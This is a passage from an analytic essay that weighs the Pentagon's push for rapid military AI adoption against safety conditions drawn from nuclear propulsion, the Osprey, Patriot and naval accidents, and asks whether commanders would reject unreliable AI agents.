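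Hegseth's comparison of risks also can't be right for every use. Suppose each run of an agent gains a command $2,000, and the command runs it 1,000 times a month. Delaying it for two months of tests costs $4 million. If the tests have a one in ten chance of catching a serious fault, they are worth the delay when that fault would cost more than $40 million. An agent that fills out travel forms could hardly do that much damage, but one that recommends targets could. In a war, the delay might also lead to deaths, which could change the answer, but someone still has to compare the risks for each use.

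### Military AI against the five conditions

The strategy appoints a leader for each of seven priority projects and requires those leaders to report progress every month, but it gives nobody the specific job of halting an unsafe model. It also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. That wording might allow the board to waive the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, though there is no public sign that it has. The department can stop using a model, as it did with Claude, but that took months and was over contract terms.

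The Pentagon has had at least four permanent chief digital and AI officers, including Cameron Stanley, since it created the post in 2022, while a director of Naval Reactors serves eight years. A new AI chief may leave before an accident investigation finishes.

Internal reporting is harder to judge from outside. The memo calls for feedback from users within days, which could help them report faults. But its monthly reports cover deployment speed and progress, and need not include near misses. Osprey crews struggled to learn about hazards even from other services flying the same aircraft. Users of a classified AI agent could find this harder still, because colleagues on another network may not be allowed to know what the agent was doing.

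Military AI clearly fails the test of slow change. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of public release and made this a main criterion for buying them. By contrast, Seapower's *Naval Reactors Celebrates 75 Years* reports that Naval Reactors has used 33 core designs in 75 years, about one every 27 months. Faster replacement removes known faults sooner, which would have helped the Osprey programme, but it also gives crews less time to learn how each version fails.

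A military that kept an old agent after companies dropped it would come closer to meeting this condition. Its staff could study the same agent for years and write reliable rules for using it. But they would also have to work with faults that nobody was correcting, much as Osprey crews have.

Independent review has weakened since the 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. In the memo, Hegseth orders officials to "eliminate blockers to" a list that includes "test and evaluation and certification". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he regards testing as one of the blockers, though the order could also mean removing obstacles that slow down testing. Legal requirements for testing major weapons still apply.

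Military AI may not have a record like the Osprey's. The conditions come from machines that can kill people, but most uses on GenAI.mil can't. The conditions matter for agents that control weapons, choose targets or break into computer networks. Too little is known about China's military accidents to say whether its armed forces meet these conditions any better.

### When commanders reject bad tools

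Defenders of rapid adoption reasonably argue that commanders don't want tools that fail in battle, so they will reject unreliable AI without outside pressure. The Marines' refusal of a noisy walking robot, described earlier, is a good example, because its failure was obvious and the Marines themselves would have suffered the consequences.

The reply is much weaker when accidents harm people other than the system's operators. A mistake by the *Vincennes* crew killed airline passengers, and Patriot errors killed aircrews. Pilots already feared flying near Patriot batteries but had no control over how the Army set up the system.

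The person choosing the tool also has to be able to see its failures. A supply officer will soon notice if an agent sends ammunition to the wrong base, but an officer reading an intelligence summary may never find out that an agent left out an important report. Sullivan's point about secrecy applies here, because commanders have no reason to complain about an error that looks like a success.

The Osprey's record suggests that visible failures and danger to the user are not enough to get a hazardous technology fixed or withdrawn. Its crashes were obvious and killed people aboard, but crews did not control the repair budget, didn't always know about the faults and had no similar aircraft to switch to. Commanders can reject an AI agent only if they know its faults, have another way to do the job and won't be penalized for refusing it.

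Users who can't reject a tool openly may find risky ways around it. Crews on US Navy ships regularly disabled a touch-screen steering system to avoid turning the rudder by accident. The captain of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* often ran the system in backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of its automatic functions. That mode removed built-in safeguards, and in 2017 confusion over the controls led to a collision that killed ten sailors.

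A commander's self-interest is therefore a good safeguard for agents that plan the unit's supplies or defend its network, but a poor one for agents that attack foreign networks or select targets, because their mistakes are harder to see and mostly harm outsiders. Attack and targeting agents are also among those that a military is most likely to keep after companies give them up, for the economic reasons given earlier.
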